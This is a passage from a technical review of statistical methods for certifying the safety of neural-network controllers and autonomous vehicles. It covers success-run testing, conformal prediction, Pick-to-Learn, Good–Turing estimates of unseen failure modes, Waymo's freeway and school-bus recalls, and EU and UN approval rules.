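The gap between the two guarantees is smaller when many runs lie above the threshold. With 1,000 runs and an ε of 5%, the threshold is the 951st-lowest score, so 49 runs exceed it. For that particular set of runs, the bound at 95% confidence is about 6.2%, the same as for a test that allows 49 failures. Safety claims are usually based on the worst run or on a test with no failures, where the gap is a factor of three.

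It is easy to read too much into the average guarantee when making a safety claim. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, trained a neural network to steer a simulated car past three obstacles to a target area. They scored each trip by how far it strayed outside a set of safe boxes. For each of three starting points they simulated 1,000 trips, and every trip scored zero. Since 0.999 × 1,001 rounds up to 1,000, the threshold was the largest of the 1,000 scores, which was zero, and they concluded that any future trip would be safe "at 99.9% confidence". From the 1,000 trips they ran, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about one in 330.

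A controller that fails on average once in 500 trips has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, and its developer would then report the same 99.9%. The average is still correct because in the other 86.5% of cases at least one trip fails, which raises the threshold above zero, and staying below it no longer means that a trip was safe.

### Setting a threshold, then testing it

New runs can test whether a threshold is reliable. Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, did this for 28 simulated systems, including pendulums, robot arms and a Segway. Their controller is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, trained to imitate the mathematically optimal controller for each system. They scored each run by how much its cost, which combines deviations from the target with control effort, exceeded the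 optimal controller's. For each system, they set the threshold at the worst score in 200 calibration runs, then counted how many of 1,000 new runs exceeded it.

On average, one new run in 201, or 0.5%, should exceed such a threshold. The observed rates averaged 0.6% but ranged from 0 to 2.1%, and 12 of the 28 systems were above 0.5%. That spread is roughly as expected, since about 37% of calibration sets should give a threshold that new runs exceed more than 0.5% of the time. From the 1,000 new runs, Bin Mohaya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on each threshold's exceedance rate, using the same binomial formula as a reliability demonstration test. At 95% confidence, every limit was 3.1% or lower, and it was 0.3% for the systems where no run exceeded the threshold. For all 28 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the highest had to rise to just under 3.8%.

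A low violation rate is weak evidence of quality if the threshold is generous. For the inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end, the threshold allowed a cost 12 times the optimum. The controller stayed within it in 99.4% of the new runs, but the worst run had a cost of about 63 times the optimum. A safety assessor should therefore compare the threshold with the limit in the claim before looking at the percentage.

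A guarantee based on scores also does not improve when every test run is well within the safety limit. Suppose a landing is unsafe above a touchdown speed of 0.15, as in Jiang and Yang's simulations, and the hardest of 99 test landings had a speed of 0.12. The engineers can be 95% confident that at most 3% of landings will exceed 0.12, so at most 3% will exceed 0.15. If the hardest landing had been at 0.02, the bound on landings above 0.15 would still be 3%. A lower bound would require an assumption about how quickly landings become rarer as touchdown speed increases, as in extrapolation from near misses.

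### Designing a controller on the same runs: the scenario approach

Everything so far assumes that the engineers froze the controller before collecting the runs. The scenario approach covers a controller designed using those runs. A scenario here is one random draw of the uncertain conditions, such as a record of the wind during one flight. Despite the similar name, the approach has little to do with scenario-based testing.

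Suppose engineers want to set the approach speed and flare height of a landing controller. They collect N wind records and choose the pair of settings that uses the least fuel while landing safely in every one. The controller has a perfect record on those winds because they chose it to have one. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable designs is always acceptable, the chance that the chosen design fails in more than a share ε of new winds is at most

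Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where d is the number of settings. This is exactly the chance of passing a test that allows d − 1 failures. For a failure limit of 5% at 95% confidence, one setting therefore takes 59 scenarios, as in a success run, and two take 93. Choosing a conformal threshold above every score is itself a design problem with one setting, so the two methods agree.

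The formula is impractical for a network with 100,000 weights, because it would need about two million scenarios to support even a 5% bound. It also requires a convex problem, and training a whole network isn't one. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by adjusting only the network's last layer, which makes training a simple convex problem. The network is a certificate, a function that proves a minimum probability of reaching the goal safely if it satisfies certain conditions in every state. The method scaled to at least ten state variables, while the paper's alternative, which checks the whole state space, became impractical beyond about five.

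However, Kong and colleagues sample states, such as positions and speeds, and the conditions may fail in a small region of them. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee inside that region. If the region contains 0.1% of the sampled states, that figure is not a failure rate per trip, because the region could lie across the only route to the goal and every trip would pass through it.

### Pick-to-Learn

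A design often depends on only a few of the scenarios, and the others could vanish without changing it. Newer bounds count those few instead of the settings, and they belong to the theory of sample compression. Pick-to-Learn forces any design method, including neural network training, into this form. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe the procedure:

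1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set.
2. Test the controller on every scenario outside the training set.
3. If any fail, move the worst one into the training set, redesign the controller and return to step 2.
4. Stop when all the remaining scenarios pass.

If k of the N scenarios ended up in the training set, the failure probability is at most the ε that solves

((1 − C) / N) × Σ [(m choose k) / (N choose k)] (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᴺ = 1, summed from m = k to N − 1

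If the controller fails on a new scenario, the procedure would have picked that scenario. The procedure picked k of the N scenarios, so the chance that it would pick the next one should be near k/N, plus a margin for sampling error. If the engineers later check another property, such as a wider safety margin, they add to k the number of remaining scenarios that violate it, so the formula counts a scenario used for design the same as a failure.

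The following limits are for 400 scenarios at 95% confidence:

| Scenarios used for design, or failures in the test | Pick-to-Learn | Test of a finished controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 4.2% |

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* that improving the Pick-to-Learn bound requires more information than the compression itself. Reusing the data therefore does weaken the guarantee, though modestly.

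### An aircraft and a drone

In *Pick-to-Learn Calibration of an MPC Policy for an Origin-to-Destination Flight Problem*, Campi and Garatti (2026) study what they call a toy problem, in which a simulated aircraft flies through uncertain crosswinds and has to avoid a zone with poor radio contact. The controller plans 20 steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Engineers can shift the aircraft's path with two settings, the position of an imaginary line that attracts the aircraft and the strength of the attraction.

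With the initial controller, some of the 400 simulated winds pushed the aircraft into the zone. After the procedure picked the worst wind and retuned the settings, one of the other 399 flights still entered the zone. After a second pick, none of the remaining 398 did. With two picks (k = 2), the probability of entering the zone on a new flight is at most 4.8%, at 99.999% confidence.

A conventional split would have worked as well here. If the engineers had tuned the settings on 100 winds and tested the result on the other 300, the limit at the same confidence would have been 3.8% with no failures and 4.6% with one. Reusing the same data for tuning and testing helps when there is too little to split, or when more data keeps improving the design.

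Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on a simulated drone that must reach a target through gusts while avoiding obstacles. With 50 recorded gust sequences, it guaranteed an average success rate above 64%, compared with 38% for an established method that first builds a set of models of the drone. Yet 50 failure-free flights by a finished controller would have supported a guarantee of about 91% at the same 99.2% confidence. In a simpler control problem with 128 scenarios, the measured failure rate was 16.4%, within the average Pick-to-Learn limit of 29.4%, but an assessor would need much more data before either number was useful for safety.

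Pick-to-Learn also requires the data to stay fixed while the controller changes, a restriction that *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (2026) imposes when applying the method to random disturbances. Engineers can replay recorded wind against every new version of an aircraft's controller because the wind doesn't react to the aircraft. Other drivers do react, so a recorded car trip shows how traffic responded to the old controller and can't simply be replayed for a new one. Replaying also requires a simulator, and the guarantee doesn't cover the simulator's errors.

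If the simulator can produce unlimited runs, there is little reason to reuse them. In *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) design a controller for an indoor farm on one set of simulated scenarios and validate it on another. If it fails validation, they redesign it and draw a fresh validation set. They divide the permitted error among the maximum number of attempts.

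### Bounds inside a running controller

Conformal thresholds can also set safety margins during deployment. Suppose a robot estimates its position from noisy sensors. In calibration runs, engineers know the true position, so they can record the largest error in each run, sort these errors, and take the threshold from the sorted list. The robot then keeps that much extra distance from obstacles.

*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this construction. Its bound covers all the sampled moments of a run together, but it holds only on average over runs, not for each particular state. If one run in 20 takes place in fog, a threshold that covers 95% of runs could be too small in every foggy run.

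The extra distance also changes the robot's path, so the robot may reach places that the calibration runs never visited. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a margin to the threshold to allow for how much the score could rise. The method needs an upper limit on that rise, which engineers have to justify separately.

Successive moments of one run are not exchangeable either, because each depends on the last. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for such data and uses a modified method. Its controller starts with wide margins and narrows them as its model of the system improves. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) re-estimates the threshold during operation to follow changing conditions. Adaptive methods of this type generally control only the long-run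 share of errors, a weakness that Trakas and colleagues used e-values to avoid.

Another option is to rely on a backup plan for safety and use statistics only to assess performance. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026), the controller checks every plan that a neural network proposes against a stored plan known to be safe, and uses the stored one if the proposal breaks a limit or scores too poorly on the control objective. In simulations of a quadcopter, a car, a robot arm and a chain of masses, the controller accepted 97.2% to 99.1% of the network's proposals. The safety proof holds however badly the network is trained, but it assumes that the model of the system is exact.

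### Where the runs come from

Authors often call these guarantees "distribution-free" because engineers don't need to know the probability distribution of the conditions, but the runs still have to come from that distribution. Bin Mohaya and colleagues varied each physical parameter by up to 10% either way, so their limits do not cover a robot arm whose load is 20% heavier than expected. Xu and colleagues drew an independent disturbance at every step of each trip. A misaligned wheel would push the car the same way at every step, so their 1,000 trips from each starting point provide no evidence about its effect. Lefringhausen and colleagues explicitly state that their guarantee is relative to an assumed model and prior.

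Papers can also make a weak result look strong by quoting a very high confidence level. For the same limit on the failure rate, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.999% takes less than four times as many failure-free runs. A limit of 4.8% still allows about one failure in 21 flights, even at 99.999% confidence.

To limit the probability of failure to one in a million, conformal prediction needs 999,999 runs for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, and about 3 million for one that holds for the particular set collected. In both cases the threshold is the worst score in the set. Pick-to-Learn at 95% confidence needs about 4.5 million scenarios if the initial controller passes them all, and almost 9 million if the design uses two of them.

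## Failure modes that testing has not revealed

A success run ends at the first failure, whatever its cause, so a run with no failures is evidence against every failure mode, including those nobody has imagined.

Suppose a controller's first failure mode occurs λ₁ times per mile, its second λ₂ times, and so on. If the modes occur independently, the chance of driving m miles without any failure is

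e^(−λ₁m) × e^(−λ₂m) × … = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)m)

After 3 million miles without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the combined rate of all failure modes is below one failure per million miles, whether that rate comes from one mode or from a million very rare ones.

A success run remains valid even if the system has unknown failure modes, as long as the trials are representative of deployment. If the test cars never drive in snow, their failure-free miles provide no evidence about any failure that snow triggers, known or unknown.

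### What a list would add

Engineers who know what triggers a failure can shorten the test by staging the trigger, as in the landing tests in violent gusts. Betschinske and colleagues describe a version of this method from an annex to ISO 21448, in which engineers multiply the trigger's frequency by the chance that the system fails when it occurs. They must estimate both factors and divide the permitted error between them, and the method works only for triggers that someone has identified.

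A list also lets engineers combine two imperfect systems. If two independent channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000, both will miss the same obstacle once in a million. Showing that each channel meets its limit takes 2,995 trials without a miss, compared with 3 million for the pair. Betschinske and colleagues warn that this works only if the channels share no failure modes. If a shared blind spot makes both channels miss one obstacle in 100,000, the pair misses about 11 times as many obstacles as calculated, and 2,995 trials have only a 3% chance of revealing the blind spot.

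Without a list of failure modes, test results are also hard to apply to new conditions. Suppose a landing controller completes 3,000 clean landings at an airfield where one landing in 100 has a strong crosswind. The assessor can be 95% confident that it fails there less than once in 1,000 landings. But only 30 of those landings had a strong crosswind, so at the same confidence level the controller could fail in up to 9.5% of landings with one. At a coastal airfield where one landing in five has a strong crosswind, it could fail in up to 1.9% of landings, which is 19 times the original limit. Engineers could keep the original limit if they showed that crosswinds don't affect this controller, but they can't show that from the clean landings alone.

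A test record with no failures cannot by itself support an upper limit on the failure probability much stricter than three divided by the number of trials. Aviation's figure of one in a billion depends on a list of failure conditions, and the calculated total risk leaves out any condition not on the list.

### The long tail

Suppose a robotaxi has 1,000 failure modes, each of which causes one failure per 100 million miles. Together they cause ten failures per million miles. In a million test miles, engineers will see about ten failures, usually from ten different modes. If they repair all ten modes perfectly, the failure rate falls by 1%, to 9.9 per million miles.

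A given total failure rate is much easier to reduce when a few modes cause most of it. The table gives the average rate that remains after testing, assuming that engineers repair every mode they see and add no new ones.

| Failure modes at the start | Initial failures per million miles | After 1 million test miles | After 10 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | under 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
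| 10, equally common | 10 | 3.7 | under 0.001 | almost 0 |
| 1,000, equally common | 10 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

All three cars are equally likely to fail a success run at the start, so the number of failure modes makes no difference to an assessor who wants to reject a bad car. But it greatly affects how much testing engineers need to improve the car. Even with perfect repairs, they would need about 324 million miles of testing, more than Waymo has driven without a human driver, to bring the third car down to San Francisco's benchmark of 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles.

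In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that developers of autonomous vehicles might never reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing the failures they find if rare events have a heavy tail, meaning there are so many of them that their combined risk is large. A car would then also need to detect when it is facing something new.

Many of these rare events are unusual combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for the pedestrian and drive on once they have crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign round. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but engineers can't list every combination that changes what a car should do.

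E. Adams found a similar pattern in large IBM software systems, where many faults were "5,000-year bugs" that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao and colleagues say these bugs made up over 60% of all faults, while Littlewood and Strigini put the share at about a third. A single fault that causes a failure every five years causes as many failures as 1,000 such bugs. The rare bugs matter more in a large fleet, because 5,000 machines running continuously will together encounter each one about once a year.

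### Counting the failures that appeared once

The modes that testers have already seen contain a clue about those they haven't. The statistician I. J. Good published the method, now known as Good–Turing estimation, in 1953. It answers a naturalist's question: after recording n animals, what is the chance that the next one belongs to a new species? The estimate is

number of species recorded exactly once / n

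*STADS* (2018) applies the idea to software testing, with new program behaviour in place of new species.

Suppose a landing controller fails in 30 of 10,000 simulated landings. Seven failure modes account for 25 of the failures, and five other modes appeared once each. The estimated chance that the next landing fails in a new way is 5/10,000, or one in 2,000. This is because exactly five of the 10,000 landings failed in a way that none of the other 9,999 did, so the next landing should have about the same chance of failing in a new way.

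In the long-tail example, ten failure modes each appeared once in a million miles, so the estimated rate of failures from unseen modes is ten per million miles. The true rate is 9.9. If one mode had caused all ten failures, the estimate would be zero and a single repair might be enough.

The estimate depends on very few observations. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model's 15 answers to one question had six different meanings. Three of the meanings appeared once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning was 20%, close to the true 21% in the constructed population. The estimate would have been 27% if four meanings had appeared once, and 13% if two had. A count of zero is especially easy to misread, because 10,000 landings without a failure give an estimate of zero, while the success-run limit is still about one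 in 3,300.

The result also depends on what counts as a separate mode. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses Good–Turing reasoning to estimate how much of real operation falls in states with too little data. In recordings from wearable motion sensors, the share of operation in states with fewer than five samples rose as the description of the wearer's movements became finer, reaching about 95% at the finest level. The same problem arises with crash reports. If an engineer files every crash under "perception error", there will soon be no mode with a single entry and the estimate will be zero, whereas treating every crash as a separate mode gives an estimate equal to the ordinary failure rate. Finer categories are safer when the right ones are in doubt, because they never lower the estimate.

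Good–Turing estimation also leaves out failure modes already seen, on the assumption that engineers have dealt with them. In the landing example, the known modes cause about 25 failures per 10,000 landings. If repairs leave a fifth of that risk in place, the total remaining risk is one failure per 1,000 landings, twice the estimate.

### Deciding when to stop looking

A tester who checks the estimate after every trial and stops when it happens to be low will stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with the kind of betting that underlies e-values. The tester's money increases after each trial that reveals no new failure mode, even if a known one recurs, and decreases after each trial that reveals a new one.

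Suppose the tester bets that the chance of a new mode is below 5%, multiplying the stake by 1.025 after each trial without one and by 0.525 after each trial with one. The stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 122 trials with no new mode, and each new mode adds about 27 trials to that number. Because most new modes turn up early, Li and colleagues average over many bets that start at different times, so that early discoveries do not ruin all of them. Their bound also requires that the chance of a new mode never rise as trials accumulate. This holds for a fixed system with fixed inputs, but a retrained controller may have new failure modes.

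Li and colleagues tried the method on records of coding agents, which are AI programs that write software. They grouped the failures into 538 modes and drew sessions at random from a pool of 4,961. On average, 3,045 sessions were enough to certify that fewer than one session in ten would show a new mode. When an automated judge did most of the labelling, the number of carefully checked labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. Every true failure must have some chance of a careful check, because otherwise any kind of failure that the judge always misses would never be found.

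A limit of one in ten is far too loose for a car or an aircraft, and the method needs at least as many trials as a success run to certify a tighter one. Even with the largest bet it allows, certifying that fewer than one trial in a million would reveal a new mode takes about 3 million trials with no new mode. Its advantage is that the tester doesn't have to start again when a known failure recurs.

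### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Under ISO 21448, engineers evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. They test the car in each known scenario and account for how often it occurs. For unknown scenarios, they must show that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence", as the standard is quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The recommended methods include exploring real roads, running long fleet tests and varying scenario parameters at random.

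Betschinske and colleagues show that the standard's worked example uses the success-run formula to convert the risk limit into a driving distance, so it deals with unknown scenarios by counting all failures over enough representative miles. Counting failures from known and unknown scenarios separately requires more miles. If engineers allow one failure per million miles in total and reserve half of that for unknown scenarios, they need about 6 million miles without a failure from an unknown scenario, instead of 3 million without any failure.

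Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving, including simulation, scenario tests and Bayesian statistics. All had substantial gaps, and none could fully replace field tests. They also quote a draft companion document, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that a car that drives itself while a person stands ready to take over needs about as much test driving as a system that a driver supervises constantly. Under the standard's formula, showing that a self-driving car meets its stricter limits would require an impractical distance. The same test mileage would therefore support a much weaker claim than a self-driving car needs.

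After release, engineers have to monitor whether their risk estimate was right. Unknown scenarios that the tests missed should appear in service, where the public bears the risk.

### Coverage of behaviour

Some researchers try to judge whether tests are thorough by what the whole system did, instead of by which neurons were active. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose measuring whether the tests have covered the relevant objects, relationships and changes of state, such as a pedestrian moving from the pavement to the road. They also call for tests of known failure modes, hazardous combinations and conditions close to the limits at which a backup controller should take over. Engineers would record the circumstances of each failure and group similar failures into modes, which can help set thresholds for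 runtime monitors.

This kind of coverage is more useful than neuron coverage, which a single input can satisfy and which, as Zheng and colleagues note, does not necessarily find more faults when it rises. But engineers can only measure coverage against a description they have written. A suite that exercises all 200 hazards on a list has full coverage even if the list omits a 201st. Zhao and colleagues objected in 2025 that even full coverage leaves the chance of a crash in a random scenario unknown. Engineers can use coverage to decide where to look next, but they still need to count failures over representative trials to estimate the risk.

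### Waymo's freeway closures and school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have a much lower crash rate than human drivers, but several failure modes have appeared in public service. Waymo began driverless freeway rides in November 2025, and construction and police activity later caused trouble. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's engineering staff already knew both could be different on freeways.

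On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, which cites the recall filing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

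On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from it.

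In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before it had turned off its flashing lights or folded back its stop arm. A separate recall in May 2026, documented in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

These incidents are consistent with Waymo's average crash record, but they contradict the claim that its cars keep out of places where people are working on the road. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so a success run that counted only crashes as failures would have recorded those miles as failure-free. The claim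 about keeping out of work areas therefore needs its own test.

The incursions also do not prove that Waymo tested too little before release. Construction was a known hazard, but a company can test a known hazard many times without encountering the variant its software can't handle. The number of incursions is not a failure rate either. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) mentions more than a dozen in the June filing. A dozen in 500 closures would be a failure rate of about one in 40, while a dozen in 100,000 would be about one in 8,000. Judging the tests requires knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, both before and after release.

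The evidence against the repairs is stronger. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents followed corrective actions for the earlier ones, just as most of the school bus violations followed the company's remedy. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired car enters fewer than one closure in 100, a developer needs 299 independent closures without an incursion. Three cars passing the same cones on the same night count as closer to one trial than three because their results are correlated.

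Koopman points to a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour hard to remove, because engineers don't know which training data will change it. That is plausible for learned systems in general, but it may not explain this case, because Waymo doesn't rely on an end-to-end network alone. An estimate of the remaining risk should include a known failure mode until testing of the repair is complete.

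### One model in every car

Robotaxis that run the same software can all misread a road closure on the same night, whereas human drivers usually make that mistake one at a time. Sharing a controller does not change the average number of failures per mile, but it can change how likely a test is to reveal them.

Suppose there are two fleets of 1,000 cars, and each fleet drives 50 million miles and averages ten crashes a year. In the first fleet, the crashes are independent. In the second, they happen only in a type of storm that comes once every ten years on average and causes 100 cars to crash. The chance of a year without a crash is about one in 22,000 for the first fleet and 90% for the second. If an assessor treated a crash-free year in the second fleet as 50 million independent miles, they would report with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most 0.06 per million miles, when the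 true rate is 0.2.

For failures of this kind, the sample size is the number of storms, and buying more cars does not increase it. Developers can get more evidence by simulating the storm or testing where it is more common, but only after someone has thought of that kind of storm. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 was also a shared event, in which Waymo's cars overloaded the staff who answer their requests for help. Koopman advises companies to plan for enough remote staff before a hurricane or earthquake happens. It also helps if cars can stop safely when nobody answers.

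When cars share a model, one software update can repair every car, but it can also give them all the same new fault.

### Deliberate attack

An operational profile gives the frequency of conditions that arise when no one is trying to cause a failure, so it does not account for an attacker who looks for the conditions in which the controller fails and produces them on purpose.

Koopman asks how a self-driving car would respond to a student standing at a street corner in a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it. Such shirts are rare, so a success run would probably miss the problem even if the car always stopped for them. But if somebody discovered that the shirt worked, anyone could print one and stop any car in the fleet. If a controller always fails on an input that occurs naturally once in a billion trips, an attacker who produces that input in one trip in 1,000 raises the failure probability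 to one in 1,000. The controller has not changed, and the earlier test result is still correct for the conditions it covered.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that security assessors can use Good–Turing estimation to judge how likely an attacker is to find a vulnerability that the assessors missed, provided that the attacker has no more resources than they had and searches no more efficiently. Suppose an assessor tries a million random inputs without finding a vulnerability. At 95% confidence, each further random input has at most about a three in a million chance of finding one. An attacker who tries 1,000 random inputs then has at most a 0.3% chance of success, but one who tries a million could have a chance as high as 95%.

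An attacker who can copy the controller and study its responses may find a weakness much sooner than a random search would. The developer therefore needs separate evidence about security, including limits on who can send signals to the car and tests by specialists who try to make the controller fail. If those specialists fail to break it in a week without access to the network's weights, that is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who has the weights and a year to study them.

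## How regulators and assessors use test evidence

A developer also has to convince others with this evidence. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them in use, as the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explains in a comparison of the two systems.

An authority can't itself measure a very low failure rate. To confirm with 95% confidence that cars meet Europe's example figure of one death per 10 million hours, it would have to run them for 30 million hours without a death. It therefore examines the manufacturer's evidence and tests a small part of it.

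### From requirements to approval

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles that serve a set area or route, and cars that park themselves. Some of its requirements are fixed numbers. Suppose another car cuts in front of an automated one. The regulation assumes that the automated car takes 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. If it is closing at v metres per second, it must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision exceeds

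v / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 seconds

At 60 kilometres per hour, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. It is 3.63 seconds for a shuttle with standing passengers, because the regulation uses a lower assumed braking rate, so the shuttle is not required to avoid some collisions that a car would have to avoid. These thresholds come from the physics of braking and involve no probabilities. The requirement that the vehicle be free of unreasonable risk is much less specific, because the manufacturer chooses the criteria for showing that the vehicle meets it.

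The manufacturer then submits a file. It describes the system, its operational design domain and the measures that keep it safe with and without component failures. It also gives the scenarios tested, the results and their uncertainty. The manufacturer may keep its confidential hazard analyses on its own premises, but it must let the authority inspect them there.

The authority, or a technical service acting for it, spot-checks whether the argument is logical and whether the manufacturer did what the file describes. It also simulates faults in individual components and conducts or witnesses a minimum set of physical tests, which simulation can't replace. One group of 14 tests puts something in the vehicle's path, such as a crossing pedestrian or a fallen bicycle. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune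 the controller to the exact cases.

A controller that fails 5% of encounters like those tested has a 49% chance of passing 14 tests run once each. Even if the tests were a random sample of real encounters, 14 passes would show at 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 19%. The tests are better at catching a vehicle that can't do the basic task. A vehicle that fails half the time has only a 1 in 16,000 chance of passing all 14.

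The manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains safely controlled in untested conditions. With conventional lane-keeping software, engineers can often use the control equations to argue how the car will behave between two tested speeds. They can't do this for a neural network, so the inference from tested to untested conditions is the weakest step in the manufacturer's case.

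An approval also requires a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting the product. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw it if it finds major problems that the manufacturer does not fix immediately. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report relevant incidents. Each vehicle records collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures along with the software version running at the time, so an analyst can count the failures of a single version.

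### Where judgement enters

The regulation calls for an overall validation target and evidence that the vehicle adds no risk in each safety-relevant scenario. Evidence for a single scenario takes far more driving than evidence for the total. Suppose the overall limit is one crash per million miles and one kind of scenario is allotted 2% of that limit. Showing at 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the overall limit takes 3 million crash-free miles, while showing that it meets the scenario's limit takes 150 million miles without a crash of that kind.

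Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the remaining risk:

- The manufacturer can simulate sampled scenarios and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs.
- It can run the new software through recorded trips and estimate how many crashes it would have had.
- It can split a failure into several conditions that must all occur together, and measure how often each occurs on real roads.

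An assessor can check the arithmetic of all three, but has to judge the assumptions, which are that the simulator is accurate, that the other drivers in a recording would have behaved the same way around the new software, and that the separate conditions are independent. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining such numbers with qualitative arguments.

Assessors need the expertise to challenge these assumptions. The Commission's rules require competence in ISO 26262, which covers electronic faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. They require other necessary technical knowledge only in general terms and do not mention statistics or machine learning.

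The 2026 amendment is stricter about automated parking. The European Commission lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for this use and capped the speed at 30 kilometres per hour. The car must avoid colliding with anything that crosses or blocks its path, and the approval authority sets the pass marks. Requiring the car to avoid every collision is practical in a car park because, with the braking figures above, a car at 30 kilometres per hour stops in about eight metres, and stopping is nearly always safe.

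### Safety cases instead of pass marks

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems and a matching global technical regulation. The UN regulation is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals, and the global one also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, automated systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and auditors must review the manufacturer's safety management system. The manufacturer must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must document the results in a safety case and keep monitoring its vehicles after release.

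A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

A safety case suits a controller whose failure modes nobody can list, because any fixed set of tests omits some of them. It can include failure counts, simulation, backup systems and the record of earlier versions, and address doubts about each.

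The drawback of a safety case is that a weak one is harder to reject than a failed test. Everybody can see when a car hits a test dummy, but two authorities may disagree about whether 50 million simulated miles are convincing. The forum is preparing guidance to make these judgements more uniform. The guidance was still a draft in September and may be adopted in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

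Many countries can also rely on one authority's judgement. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, the British representative answered that they applied only to the authority granting it. A manufacturer could therefore apply wherever it expects the easiest assessment. Authorities can reduce both problems by refusing any safety case that doesn't state the failure event, the exposure, the limit and the confidence level.

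### Proven in use

ISO 26262 offers another route for a component that already has a service record. Its manufacturer can reuse it in a new vehicle without repeating all the development evidence, if the component has run long enough without an "observable incident". This means a failure that somebody reported to the manufacturer, that the component caused and that could have led to a hazard. The standard grades hazards from A, the least dangerous, to D:

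| Hazard class | Limit on incidents | Incident-free hours required | Hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 per billion hours | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
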